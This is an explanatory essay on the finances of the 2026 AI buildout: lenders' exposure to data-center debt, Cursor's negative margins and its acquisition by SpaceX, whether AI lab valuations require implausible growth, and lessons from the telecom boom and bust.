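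Some of these lenders were under pressure before any large AI borrower had failed. 董 summarizes the Fed's findings that BDC prices had recently fallen, investors were withdrawing more money than they put in, and funds were limiting withdrawals. These limits protect a fund from having to sell loans cheaply, but they make investors wait to get their money back.

Banks look better protected. Their exposure of nearly $1 trillion covers large technology companies and utilities as well as data-center developers, special-purpose vehicles and private credit funds, so much of it is to borrowers that could survive the failure of a lab. The Fed also tests each year whether the largest banks could withstand a severe recession. A bank that lends to a private credit fund is usually first in line to be repaid, so the fund's investors have to lose a lot before the bank loses anything.

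But banks sometimes hold more of this debt than they intended. A group including JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG arranged $38 billion of construction loans for Texas and Wisconsin data centers that Oracle had agreed to lease. The group planned to sell much of the debt to other investors, but as of April 2026 this was taking months. If demand for the debt had fallen during that time, the banks would have been left with loans they had meant to sell.

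Central bankers have so far worried more about a fall in markets than about missed rent. Barr was less concerned about direct losses because debt still pays for a limited part of the boom and the largest banks have plenty of capital. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, also said in August that he was "not as worried about the financial stability from the leverage right now" because companies with high earnings were doing the borrowing, as quoted in The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). Apollo's Slok pointed out that the data-center boom was still less than half the size of the US housing boom, which peaked at 6.6% of the economy.

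That may become less reassuring as borrowing grows. EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026) describes a study of ten large US technology companies. The data center builders were investing almost as much as their operations brought in and relying more on debt, while chipmakers could still fund their own expansion.

A fairly small loss could spread through hedge funds. The Fed found that their borrowing was the highest since its data began in 2013. Suppose a fund has $10 billion of its own money and borrows $40 billion to buy $50 billion of shares and bonds. A 10% fall in prices wipes out half of its own money. Its lenders may then demand repayment, forcing the fund to sell. Its sales push prices down further, which can force other funds to sell assets too, including ones unrelated to AI.

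In September and October, the New York Fed asked 23 contacts at banks, brokers and investment funds about the main risks to the financial system over the next 12 to 18 months. AI was cited by 87% of them, up from 50% of the 20 contacts asked in the spring. Their concerns included high share prices and AI-assisted cyberattacks, so the figure isn't a forecast that borrowers will default.

### Would the government step in?

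Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, said on television in September 2026 that the labs face legal liabilities too large for private investors. He thought their only solution was to tell the government "nationalise us, please". Feeley extends the argument to the lenders. He expects the US government to treat computing capacity as strategic infrastructure, and so to keep data centers running when a large tenant fails. Data-center debt would then resemble mortgage debt after 2008, when the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that backed much of the US mortgage market.

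Feeley presents this as his own prediction, and its weakest step is the assumption that saving data centers means saving their lenders. A data center can keep running after its owner goes bankrupt. If it cost $38 billion and a new owner buys it for $15 billion, the new owner can keep the chips running for customers who pay much lower rents. The original shareholders and junior lenders bear the loss. A government that wanted the computing capacity could also buy it at the lower price.

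Officials would be more likely to rescue lenders if the lenders' losses threatened banks or ordinary savers, as they did in 2008. Barr's and Williams's comments suggest that officials don't see that danger as immediate. But the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, said in November that staff were modeling scenarios that included disappointing results from AI. Barr warned that poor returns could slow the economy by reducing investment and household spending, even without a banking crisis.

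Investors don't seem to be counting on a rescue either. If they thought the government would protect Oracle's lenders, they would have little reason to demand 8.65% interest or to pay $1 million upfront for insurance. But these prices reflect the risk of lending to single companies. Lenders who rely on the same few tenants are likely to get into trouble together, and a failure that involved OpenAI, Oracle and several large private credit funds would put much more pressure on the government to step in.

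## What happens to companies built on another company's model?

Software companies that build on Claude or GPT depend on access to a lab's models rather than on its payments. Cursor, which helps programmers write code with AI, has had to compete with one of its own suppliers and has faced the threat of losing access to models. It was losing money on its sales in January 2026, and SpaceX bought it for $60 billion in August.

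### How a supplier squeezes its customer

A company like Cursor buys tokens from a lab, adds an editor and other software, and charges programmers for the result. The lab sets the price of the tokens, which are often the company's biggest expense. The lab can also see from its own sales records which customers are buying more each month, so it can learn that coding tools are selling well without reading anyone's prompts, and then launch its own.

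Suppose a lab spends $40 to produce the tokens for a month of coding and sells them for $100. An independent company that buys those tokens loses money if it charges its customers less than $100, while the lab can charge $80 for its own tool and still make $40.

Undercutting also costs the lab money, because it would have made $60, or $20 more, by selling the same tokens to the independent company. A monopolist would have little reason to give up that $20. But if the independent company can switch to another lab's model, the first lab risks making nothing, so it may accept a lower profit to deal with programmers directly. Competition between labs therefore makes models cheaper for software companies, but also gives labs a reason to compete with those companies.

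The real price gap can be much larger. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has a $200 monthly plan that may use up to $5,000 of compute, according to The Decoder. A competitor that paid $5,000 for the same compute would lose $4,800 a month on such a subscriber if it matched the plan's price. Most subscribers presumably use far less, and Anthropic's own costs are lower if the estimate values compute at the prices outside customers pay.

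### Why Cursor lost money on its sales

Cursor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering the service, started out slightly positive and stayed that way for at least the company's first year, according to the blogger ethanding in *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption*.

Subscriptions became expensive for Cursor when some programmers used the tool heavily. If ten subscribers each pay $20 a month, and nine use $5 of tokens each while the tenth uses $150, the company takes in $200 and spends $195. If everyone's usage doubles, it spends $390 and still takes in $200. The newsletter Newcomer reported that a subset of individual developers was causing most of Cursor's losses this way, because Cursor paid Anthropic for the compute they used. Corporate customers were more profitable because their price depended partly on usage.

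In July 2025, Cursor started charging individual users by usage as well, which passed the labs' fees on to those users, according to TechCrunch's *Why Cursor’s CEO believes OpenAI, Anthropic competition won’t crush his startup*. Investors told TechCrunch that AI coding editors in general were losing money because of what they paid the labs.

Even with the new pricing, Cursor's gross margin was −23% in the quarter ending in January 2026, The Information reported, so it spent $123 on delivering its service for every $100 of revenue. Sacra estimates that Cursor's annualized revenue was $1.2 billion at the end of 2025. If revenue ran at that rate throughout the quarter, Cursor took in about $300 million and lost about $70 million before paying for research, sales staff or offices.

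The true margin may have been worse. According to The Information, Cursor is one of several start-ups that record part of their inference bill as marketing. A company with $100 of revenue and $90 of inference costs has a gross margin of 10%, but if it records $30 of those costs as marketing, it reports a margin of 40% and the same overall loss. Gross margins are therefore hard to compare across these companies, most of which are private and don't publish accounts.

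Claude Code reached $1 billion of annualized revenue within six months of its launch in mid-2025 and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Cursor's annualized revenue kept growing too, reaching $4 billion in May by Sacra's estimate, with about 60% coming from large companies. Competition from its supplier seems to have hurt Cursor's margins more than its sales.

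### Cheaper models

Cursor reduced its costs by sending more requests to cheaper models, including its own. About 20 researchers built its Composer models by further training open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen on Cursor's own data. One version, Composer 1.5, became the second most popular model on the platform, The Decoder reported, and was much cheaper for Cursor to run than Anthropic's large models were to buy. Sacra credits Composer and routing to cheaper models with raising Cursor's gross margin slightly above zero by April 2026.

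The table shows why a partial switch could be enough. It starts from the −23% margin and assumes that all of Cursor's delivery costs are model fees and that the cheaper model costs a fifth as much for the same work.

| Share of work moved to the cheaper model | Delivery cost per $100 of revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $123 | −23% |
| 25% | $98 | 2% |
| 50% | $74 | 26% |
| 75% | $49 | 51% |

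A price one-fifth of a competitor's is realistic for some models. At its launch in July 2026, Grok 4.5, which SpaceX's AI division trained with Cursor's help, cost $6 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. The difference was smaller for input tokens, at $2 and $5.

The savings disappear if the cheaper model needs many more attempts, or if customers leave because it fails at hard problems. Ethanding thought open models still weren't good enough for the most difficult coding. The calculation also leaves out the cost of developing Composer, which Cursor has to pay regardless of how many customers it has.

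### From independent company to Grok Build

Training better models takes more compute than most software companies can afford. In April 2026, Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX's AI division to train its models faster, and SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. In June, SpaceX signed a binding agreement to pay that price entirely in shares, as Dina (2026) reported in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*. The price was about 15 times Cursor's annualized revenue in May.

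The purchase closed on 14 August. Cursor (2026) told customers that access to SpaceX's chips would let it build models that were stronger and cheaper to run. So Cursor dealt with its dependence on model suppliers partly by becoming part of one.

But programmers had chosen Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between models, according to *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026). Two weeks after the sale, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and provide no new models before then. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that its contract let it cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. It said it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

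OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for. That isn't long for a company with thousands of corporate customers, and losing access to new models would have hurt it sooner. On the OpenRouter marketplace, a frontier model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks, so a tool limited to OpenAI's August models would have looked dated by November.

In the end, OpenAI didn't cut Cursor off. When the deadline arrived, OpenAI extended it, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with stronger limits on how SpaceX could use the outputs of OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build two days earlier, and the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family. Even under the original plan, programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in it by buying access directly from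 OpenAI.

This dispute is weak evidence that labs cut off customers just for being successful. OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, and Cursor was growing fast for most of that time. OpenAI withdrew only after a company run by Musk, who had sued OpenAI, bought Cursor. Still, OpenAI sells a rival coding tool, Codex, which the research firm IDC (2026) expected to benefit from the withdrawal.

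Anthropic also competes with Cursor but kept supplying it. IDC thought a plausible reason was that Anthropic needed SpaceX's computing capacity. An independent Cursor would have had no data centers to offer in return.

### What the other defenses cost

Using several suppliers protects a company if one raises its prices or withdraws, but the company has to test its product with each model and may miss discounts for buying everything from one lab. Having several suppliers offers less protection in coding, because Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX all sell their own coding tools.

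A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it even if the supplier stops offering it. Open-weight models also hold down the prices that labs charge everyone else, as Patience (2026) argues in *Edition 15*. But they're a few months behind the best closed models. Competitors can download them too, so if every coding tool's costs fall by half, competition may force toolmakers to pass most of the saving on to programmers.

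A company keeps more of the saving if it has something its competitors can't copy, such as data from its own users. In *After Anthropic, AI's low-calorie growth is over*, Monasterio (2026) expects AI companies without a real advantage to lose. Cursor had useful data, but turning it into a better model took researchers and computing power, and Cursor has to repeat some of that work whenever a better base model comes out.

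Switching costs can protect a company too. PitchBook argues they protect Claude Code better than leading a benchmark does. Cursor's corporate customers may be similarly reluctant to leave, but winning them required a large sales team.

Long contracts can secure supply and a lower price. But a start-up that promises Anthropic minimum spending in return for cheaper tokens takes on the risk that labs face with their own suppliers. It may also overpay. If it commits to a price 20% below the market and prices then fall 41%, as in the figures Tunguz reported, it pays $80 for tokens that used to cost $100 and that its competitors now buy for $59. And a contract may end if the company is sold, as Cursor found.

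Companies that need fewer tokens for each dollar of sales are in a much better position than Cursor, whose heaviest users were paying mainly for tokens. A hypothetical company might charge insurers $1 to summarize a claim, using 30,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens. At July's list prices, each summary would cost 30 cents with GPT-5.6 Sol or 6 cents with OpenAI's cheaper Luna model, leaving a gross margin of 70% or 94% before other delivery costs. If Sol's price doubled, the company would still have a 40% margin, and it could move the easier claims to Luna.

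### Are these companies financially fragile?

Thin margins make a company more vulnerable to higher model prices than to a fall in demand. Suppose a company has $100 of revenue and pays $95 in model fees. If half its customers leave, its revenue falls to $50 and its fees to $47.50, so it still makes money on its sales. If the lab raises prices by 10% and the company can't pass the increase on, its fees rise to $104.50 and it loses money on every sale.

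Data-center owners owe the same debt payments even after a tenant leaves. A software company that buys tokens as it needs them has no comparable bill, although it still has to pay its staff. If it fails, most of the loss falls on its shareholders and employees, unless it has borrowed heavily or committed to minimum payments to a lab.

Cursor's finances fit that description. When Cursor had around 150 employees, Newcomer found no warning signs on its balance sheet, despite its negative gross margin. Its losses probably grew a lot after that, but so did investors' enthusiasm, and its shareholders ended up with $60 billion of SpaceX stock. Other companies may not find such a generous buyer. The Information has described Cognition, another maker of coding tools, as combining "booming growth" with "high cash burn", though that spending could be on staff and research as well as model fees.

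The evidence suggests that companies built on another company's model depend on their suppliers to an unusually risky degree, but it doesn't show the kind of financial fragility found at CoreWeave or Oracle. Cursor recovered by using cheaper models that other developers had published, so the risk would be greater if only one or two labs survived.

Companies like Cursor keep only a small part of the industry's revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI's share of AI start-ups' revenue had risen to 89%, according to a headline in The Information. The other start-ups keep less than the remaining 11%, because they pay some of it to the labs.

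If many of these companies failed at once, the damage could spread through their payments to the labs. When Cursor was spending $123 for every $100 it earned, its investors were covering the other $23, and much of that money counted as revenue at the labs. If investors stopped covering such losses, the labs would lose those sales while still owing their own suppliers.

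## Can the expected growth survive with only a few suppliers?

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, investors valued it at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. That valuation makes sense only if revenue keeps growing for years, and the companies building data centers for the labs are counting on that growth too. So far, the growth has come from a market with several competing labs. If only two or three survive, they might charge more and buy less compute, or waste less money and have more to invest.

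### What Anthropic's share price assumes

Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 per share, above the range it had proposed (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The shares closed their first day at just over $97, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Major US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day on worries about AI's prospects, so investors weren't just buying anything connected with AI.

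A rough calculation shows how much growth the listing price requires. Suppose shareholders want a return of 10% a year, all of it from a rising share price. Anthropic would then have to be worth $2.4 trillion in five years. If investors by then value it like a mature company, at 25 times its yearly profit, it would need to earn $97 billion a year. The revenue required depends on its profit margin.

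| Profit margin in 2031 | Revenue needed | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $242 billion | 29% |
| 25% | $387 billion | 42% |
| 10% | $966 billion | 70% |

The calculation ignores any new shares Anthropic issues, which would raise all these numbers. Even so, growth of 29% or 42% a year would be slow for a company whose revenue rose about that much in a single quarter. But a 40% margin is much easier to imagine with two or three labs than with eight, so a shareholder who expects only modest growth probably also expects weak competition.

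Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use the hyperscalers' capital spending to infer how productive these companies expect AI to become. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $381 billion in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter estimate that this will reach $1.09 trillion in 2027. In their model, companies buy equipment until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to pay investors and cover depreciation, so if they suddenly want much more equipment, they must expect it to be more productive. To justify the 2027 estimate, productivity in the AI sector has to rise about 2.7-fold.

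That one jump would add a total of about 5 percentage points to US economic growth by 2030. Wachter and Wachter also allow for more jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance in each of two years. The added growth then ranges up to 58 points, and AI's share of the economy ranges from 8% to 39%.

The method assumes that companies have good reason to spend this much. The same reasoning would have implied that telecom companies, which were also investing heavily in 1999, were due a productivity boom large enough to pay for that investment, but many of them were bankrupt within a few years.

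### What an exponential demands

Anthropic's first reported figure for third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. Mowshowitz wrote that this "was not good growth" and expected it to pick up again. If revenue merely kept growing at that rate for eight more quarters, it would reach

4 × $16.8 billion × 1.45⁸ ≈ $1.3 trillion a year

The final figures for the quarter were slightly higher, at $17 billion and 47%, and would give almost $1.5 trillion. The table compares growth of 45% a quarter with two slower rates, including the 7% a month that Sacra's estimates imply for August to October.

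| Years from now | 45% a quarter | 7% a month | 10% a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $67 billion | $67 billion | $67 billion |
| 1 | $297 billion | $151 billion | $98 billion |
| 2 | $1,313 billion | $341 billion | $144 billion |
| 3 | $5,805 billion | $768 billion | $211 billion |

In October 2025, the research firm Gartner forecast that the world would spend about $6.1 trillion on information technology in 2026, including about $1.4 trillion on software. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing 45% a quarter, it would nearly match that software spending within two years. After five years, it would be around $113 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy.

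AI labs' sales could outgrow the software market, because labs also sell AI that does work companies now pay people to do. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane et al., 2026) found that companies producing AI models already account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output, although most businesses use AI lightly or not at all. Todd's scoring of past forecasts is another reason not to dismiss high forecasts. But growth has to slow somewhere between $300 billion and $5.8 trillion, and a supplier that signed a 15-year lease needs to know roughly where.

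Customers can pay for AI only out of what it earns or saves them. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July 2026 that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total to US productivity since 2019. He expected productivity growth to rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, not the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. An extra percentage point a year would add about 4 points over four years, close to the lowest of Wachter and Wachter's scenarios.

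One extra percentage point of growth in a $31.5 trillion economy is worth about $315 billion in the first year and about $630 billion a year by the second. The second figure is about half of the $1.3 trillion a year that Anthropic would be taking in if it kept growing at 45% a quarter. Furman's forecast doesn't cap the labs' revenue, because they also sell abroad, and because a company that spends $50,000 on AI instead of $100,000 on a salary adds to a lab's revenue even if the company's output doesn't rise. Still, it would be surprising if one lab took in $1.3 trillion while US productivity grew at 2.5%.

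Compute growth runs into a similar limit once the labs can no longer take a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that quadrupling their compute every year would then require the industry to more than double its capital expenditure every year, even allowing for better chips. If capital expenditure starts at $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubles each year, it reaches $8 trillion in 2030, a quarter of today's US economy. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already making the whole economy grow dramatically faster.

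Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop if spending stops growing. Flat spending would still add chips every year, the chips would keep improving, and labs could find better methods with the compute they have. A lab can manage with flat spending, but a chipmaker that has built factories for doubling orders would be in financial trouble.

### How concentration could slow growth

Prices would probably rise if there were fewer labs. In the free-entry model used earlier, the price rises by a third when the number of labs falls from three to two. The effect on growth depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%.

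| Elasticity | Change in use | Change in the labs' revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −13% | +15% |
| 1 | −25% | None |
| 2 | −44% | −25% |

In the first row, the labs and their suppliers have opposite interests, because the labs earn more from fewer tokens and so need fewer chips.

That row may be the closest to today's market. *State of AI* found that demand responded only weakly to price. In Tunguz's figures, prices fell 41% and usage rose 50%, which implies an elasticity of about 0.8 if the lower prices caused all of the extra use. Some of the extra use would have happened anyway, so the true elasticity is probably lower. Elasticity could be much higher over several years, because companies may redesign their work around cheap AI.

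*Fundamental instability* (Noam, 2006) reports that competition in the early telephone industry lowered American prices and raised the industry's growth from 6.3% a year in the 1880s to 21.5% in the 1890s. In Stockholm, the monthly charge fell from $40 under a monopoly to $12 with competition, and a larger share of people had telephones than anywhere else in Europe. All the competitors eventually failed or sold out. The number of telephone lines still grew by an average of 3.7% a year from 1920 to the end of the century, with AT&T dominating the American market for most of that time.

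So growth continued under the monopoly, but much more slowly. Competition can't explain all of the growth in the 1890s, because new technologies usually grow faster than mature ones. Noam also calls this evidence anecdotal.

A lab that fails also stops buying compute. Suppose suppliers sell $400 billion of compute a year, $100 billion of it to a lab that then goes bankrupt. If the surviving labs buy 30% more than before, sales come to $390 billion. The suppliers had prepared for 30% growth overall, or $520 billion, so they are a quarter short even though the surviving labs bought as much as expected. Those labs may buy more to serve the failed lab's customers, but taking on more customers doesn't guarantee that they will. After the telecom bust, people kept making more calls and sending more data, but network companies cut their investment by half and the equipment industry collapsed.

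The survivors could also negotiate lower prices from their suppliers. A data-center owner with only one possible tenant may have to accept rent that covers little more than its running costs, whereas competition among several tenants would let it hold out for its full costs. It won't build another data center on those terms. Long contracts protect existing owners for a while, so the damage to growth would come later, when new projects don't get started.

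Suppliers currently have most of the bargaining power. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, reported in May that demand from AI companies had been pushing up input prices for two years, and that the higher costs were reaching buyers of consumer electronics. Carollo and colleagues also found higher prices for memory chips. These prices come from a market where several large buyers compete for scarce equipment, so they are weak evidence about a market with two buyers and a surplus.

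### How concentration could help

Rival attempts at a hard problem can raise the chance of solving it, although Vipra and Korinek argued that a single lab would be cheapest because nobody would pay for the same research twice. If three labs each have an independent 50% chance of finding an improvement, the chance that at least one finds it is 87.5%. A single lab could make three attempts, but it would have less reason to if no rival could take its customers. The labs keep most of their research secret, so outsiders can't measure how much of it overlaps.

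Duplication is easy to overestimate, even when it's visible. Gerena, in *Beyond the Turmoil*, describes telecom companies digging up the streets of Washington to lay cables beside the ones a competitor had laid the month before. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on trenches. But *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* shows that many national networks consisted partly of fiber that companies had swapped with or leased from each other. When the study counted only the routes each company owned, it found no evidence that too many companies had built networks.

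Telecom companies also saved fairly little by being larger. Noam cites estimates that doubling a company's size lowers its average cost by around 3–10%. AI labs might save more, because research is such a large part of their costs. But a merger that cut costs by 10% and raised prices by a third would still make AI more expensive for customers.

Higher margins could also pay for more investment. There is some evidence for this in telecom, where research dwindled once prices no longer covered companies' fixed costs. A lab that keeps $30 billion of profit from $100 billion of sales can fund more experiments than one that keeps $10 billion.

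It is less clear whether it would choose to. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. Without rivals, more of the profit might go to shareholders. Some companies are also investing more than their profits can fund. Alphabet, for example, reported negative free cash flow in July despite its very profitable search business.

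The evidence that concentration slows growth is somewhat better than the evidence that it boosts growth, though most of the evidence for a slowdown comes from the telephone industry. The labs' suppliers have more reason to worry than the labs, because a lab with little competition can make up for lower use by charging more.

### When the forecasts add up to more than the market

Suppose investors expect the AI market to reach $900 billion a year in revenue, and value each of three labs as if it will capture half of that revenue. With a profit margin of 25% and a price of 25 times profit, each lab is valued at $2.8 trillion, and the three together at $8.4 trillion. But at the same margin and multiple, the whole market is worth only $5.6 trillion. Investors will therefore lose a combined $2.8 trillion even if the market grows as they forecast.

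This is still true when nobody knows which lab will win. If each lab has a one-in-three chance of taking the whole market, its expected revenue is $300 billion, not $450 billion. Each lab's investors can reasonably hope for more than a third of the market, but the labs' expected shares can't add up to more than 100%.

An industry can build too much capacity even if no single investor is foolish. The people who buy a lab's shares tend to be those who think most highly of it, and it's hard to bet against a private company. According to Noam, telecom companies' projections of their shares of the long-distance market were too optimistic when taken together. Each company built enough capacity to overwhelm its competitors, which would have made sense if that company had won.

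OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion in October. With the same assumptions as before and a 25% margin, it needs about $322 billion of revenue in five years to justify that valuation. Anthropic needs $387 billion to justify its own, which brings the total to roughly $710 billion. If their combined revenue triples once more before growth slows, as in the faster of the two paths based on You and Bye's figures, they pass that total by 2029. If growth has already begun to slow, they reach about $615 billion by August 2031, and at least one of the valuations is too high. With a 10% margin, they need nearly $1.8 trillion, which is more than they would have in 2031 on either path.

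Labs can also have large shares of different markets. One lab might sell half of all coding tools while another sells half of all consumer subscriptions, and both could be worth what investors paid. This works only if they stay out of each other's markets, but Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX all already sell coding tools.

The same problem can arise between the labs and their suppliers. Suppose that from each dollar of a lab's revenue, shareholders expect 40 cents in profit, suppliers expect 60 cents, and staff and other costs take 20 cents. Those claims add up to $1.20. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, and their estimate for Alphabet partly on contracts to supply TPU chips, which Anthropic uses heavily. Each contract may look sound by itself, but the same two labs have to earn enough to honor all of them.

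### The telecom boom and bust

In the late 1990s, telecom companies built fiber-optic networks for an internet that most people expected to grow quickly. It did, but many of the companies still went bankrupt. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the boom to 1997, after changes in technology and regulation, and the start of the bust to 2000.

Noam reports that long-distance network companies increased their capital expenditure by 29% a year from 1996 to 2001, or about 3.6-fold in total. Meanwhile, the cost of adding bandwidth fell by 54% a year, so each dollar bought about 2.2 times as much as the year before. Together, these rates imply that the capacity companies added grew about 2.8-fold each year, so traffic could have doubled every year and still fallen further behind.

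Some companies had over 90% of their fiber unused, or "dark". The price of a circuit fell by 50–70% a year between 1998 and 2003. When prices fall by 60%, a company has to sell two and a half times as much to keep its revenue steady. Long-distance calls, data and wireless use were all growing at double-digit rates, but this was far too slow to offset the fall in prices.

The industry had accumulated more than $1 trillion of debt worldwide, and its shares lost $4 trillion. It cut more than 180,000 jobs in the US. Hundreds of companies failed, including Winstar, a provider of high-speed internet access. PBS's *Boom and Bust* shows an auction of the bankrupt company's property.

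Noam blames the economics of networks. They are expensive to build, carrying one more call costs almost nothing, and new capacity takes years to arrive. Each company therefore has reason to expand, but together they build too much, and competition pushes prices down towards running costs. He expected the pattern to repeat whenever demand caught up. The Cato Institute blames the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecom regulator, for attracting too many companies by giving newcomers cheap access to existing networks. If Cato is right, the lesson for AI is weaker, because no regulator is forcing OpenAI to share its models, although AI does have the cost structure that Noam describes.

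Fierce competition first ruined the suppliers' customers, and the bust then left fewer, larger companies. A standard measure of concentration adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so four equal companies score 4 × 25² = 2,500. By Noam's calculation, the average for American telecom services rose from 1,828 around 1996 to 2,261 in 2005, equivalent to going from about five and a half equal competitors to four and a half.

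Customers benefited from the cheap bandwidth almost immediately. Stronger telecom companies could benefit too, since buying a competitor's network in a downturn cost less than building one and didn't add to the surplus. The new owner could make money at prices that had ruined the first one, as with a data center sold in bankruptcy. The original investors lost their money even though they were right about the internet. The Lowy Institute notes that the fiber eventually proved valuable, as railways had after their own crashes, but that the crash destroyed large amounts of capital.

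### Where AI differs from fiber

The AI buildout is much larger. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, compares it with earlier American construction booms.

| Buildout | Years | Average yearly investment, share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecom and fiber | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
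| AI (projected) | 2025–2032 | 2.8% |

The AI figure assumes that companies build all 200 gigawatts of data centers they have announced or planned for 2026–2032. They have about 50 gigawatts today and 36 under construction, and will probably cancel some of the rest. The Federal Reserve counts more than $1.1 trillion of public debt tied to advanced computing. That debt is already comparable in dollars, but it is a smaller burden because the economy is much larger.

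AI capacity is also growing about as fast as telecom capacity did. Epoch AI estimates that companies installed 2.7 times as much AI compute in 2025 as in 2024, and new bandwidth grew 2.8-fold a year during the telecom boom. Customers have so far absorbed the new AI capacity. Rents for AI chips rose for much of 2026, and Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year despite price cuts. Telecom companies at the same stage had miles of unused fiber. Reports of unsold servers in late November make this difference less reassuring than it was in the summer. Much of the AI spending also comes from companies like Microsoft and Alphabet, which have large profits from other businesses, while many of the fiber builders had no other source of income.

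The most important difference from fiber may be how quickly AI equipment ages. Fiber that sat unused still worked years later, when video and other services began using it. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a 200-megawatt AI campus at $8.2 billion, of which about $5.6 billion is computing equipment. If that equipment loses 28% of its value each year, only $1.5 billion is left after four years. Even if the building and power connections keep their full value, half of the original investment is gone.

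Because chips age quickly, a slump is worse for their owners and leaves less for bargain hunters to buy. A surplus of chips also can't last as long as a surplus of fiber, because old chips soon stop being worth running. The surviving labs would have to start ordering again within a few years, but that might be too late for a supplier with quarterly loan payments.

### What a reversal would do to the economy

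In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates that the buildout by itself had raised US GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Companies were spending about $840 billion a year on data centers and the equipment inside them. That was 2.5% of GDP, 1.3 percentage points above the earlier trend. But imported equipment accounted for about 1 percentage point of that increase, and imports don't count towards US output.

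The stock market matters as much. Just seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch, and people who feel richer spend more. Including the stock gains raises Furman's estimate to 0.6% of GDP and implies that unemployment is about 0.3 percentage points lower than it would have been. He also sees signs that AI is making workers more productive, but calls them "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of his estimate.

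Using a model that the Federal Reserve uses for forecasting, Furman estimated that if the data-center boom ended and the AI stock gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. That is well short of a recession. One reason the effect is this small is that the boom has pushed up interest rates and squeezed other investment. Spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell 13% in a year, and some of it could return if borrowing became cheaper.

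Furman warns that this is only one model. His simulation covers only lost investment and lost stock-market wealth, so a wave of defaults among data-center owners and their lenders could make the damage worse than it estimates. Companies outside the US that make the imported chips and servers would bear much of the direct loss of sales.
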